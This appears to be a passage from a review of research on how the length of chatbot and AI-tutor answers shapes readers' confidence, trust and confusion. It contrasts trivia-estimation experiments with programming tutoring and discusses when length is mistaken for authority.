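The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues and the tutoring study covered answers of very different lengths. In the experiment, readers' confidence rose as answers went from about 9 words to a median of at most 115. The tutor's replies were typically around four times as long as that. Readers may welcome a first paragraph of reasons but lose patience after several more, in which case confidence would rise with length and then level off or fall. Neither study can show at what length confidence would stop rising.

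The reader's task probably matters as much as the range of lengths. Participants who estimated probabilities could treat each extra sentence as another sign that the model knew the subject, without having to use it. A student fixing a program has to find the relevant sentence and apply it. Extra text makes that harder, and if the fix fails, the student gets feedback that a reader of trivia never gets.

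Readers are most likely to mistake length for authority when the text is easy to read, they can't evaluate the individual claims, and the claims won't soon be tested. Political conversations with a chatbot often meet these conditions, since a model can produce claims far faster than anyone can check them. Length is more likely to put readers off when they need something specific from the text, when the wording is difficult, or when they know enough to recognise weak arguments and care enough to look for them. The high ratings for fluent, wrong answers about *The Lord of the Rings* suggest that knowledge alone may not be enough.

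A reader who is put off by a long answer doesn't necessarily become sceptical of it. Sharmin and colleagues measured confusion, not trust, and a student who can't follow 500 words from a tutor may decide that the subject is difficult rather than that the tutor is wrong. The programmers who compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones noticed that ChatGPT's were less concise but still missed many of its errors. Irritation with a long answer may lead people to skim it or ask for a shorter one, but neither helps them tell whether it is true.
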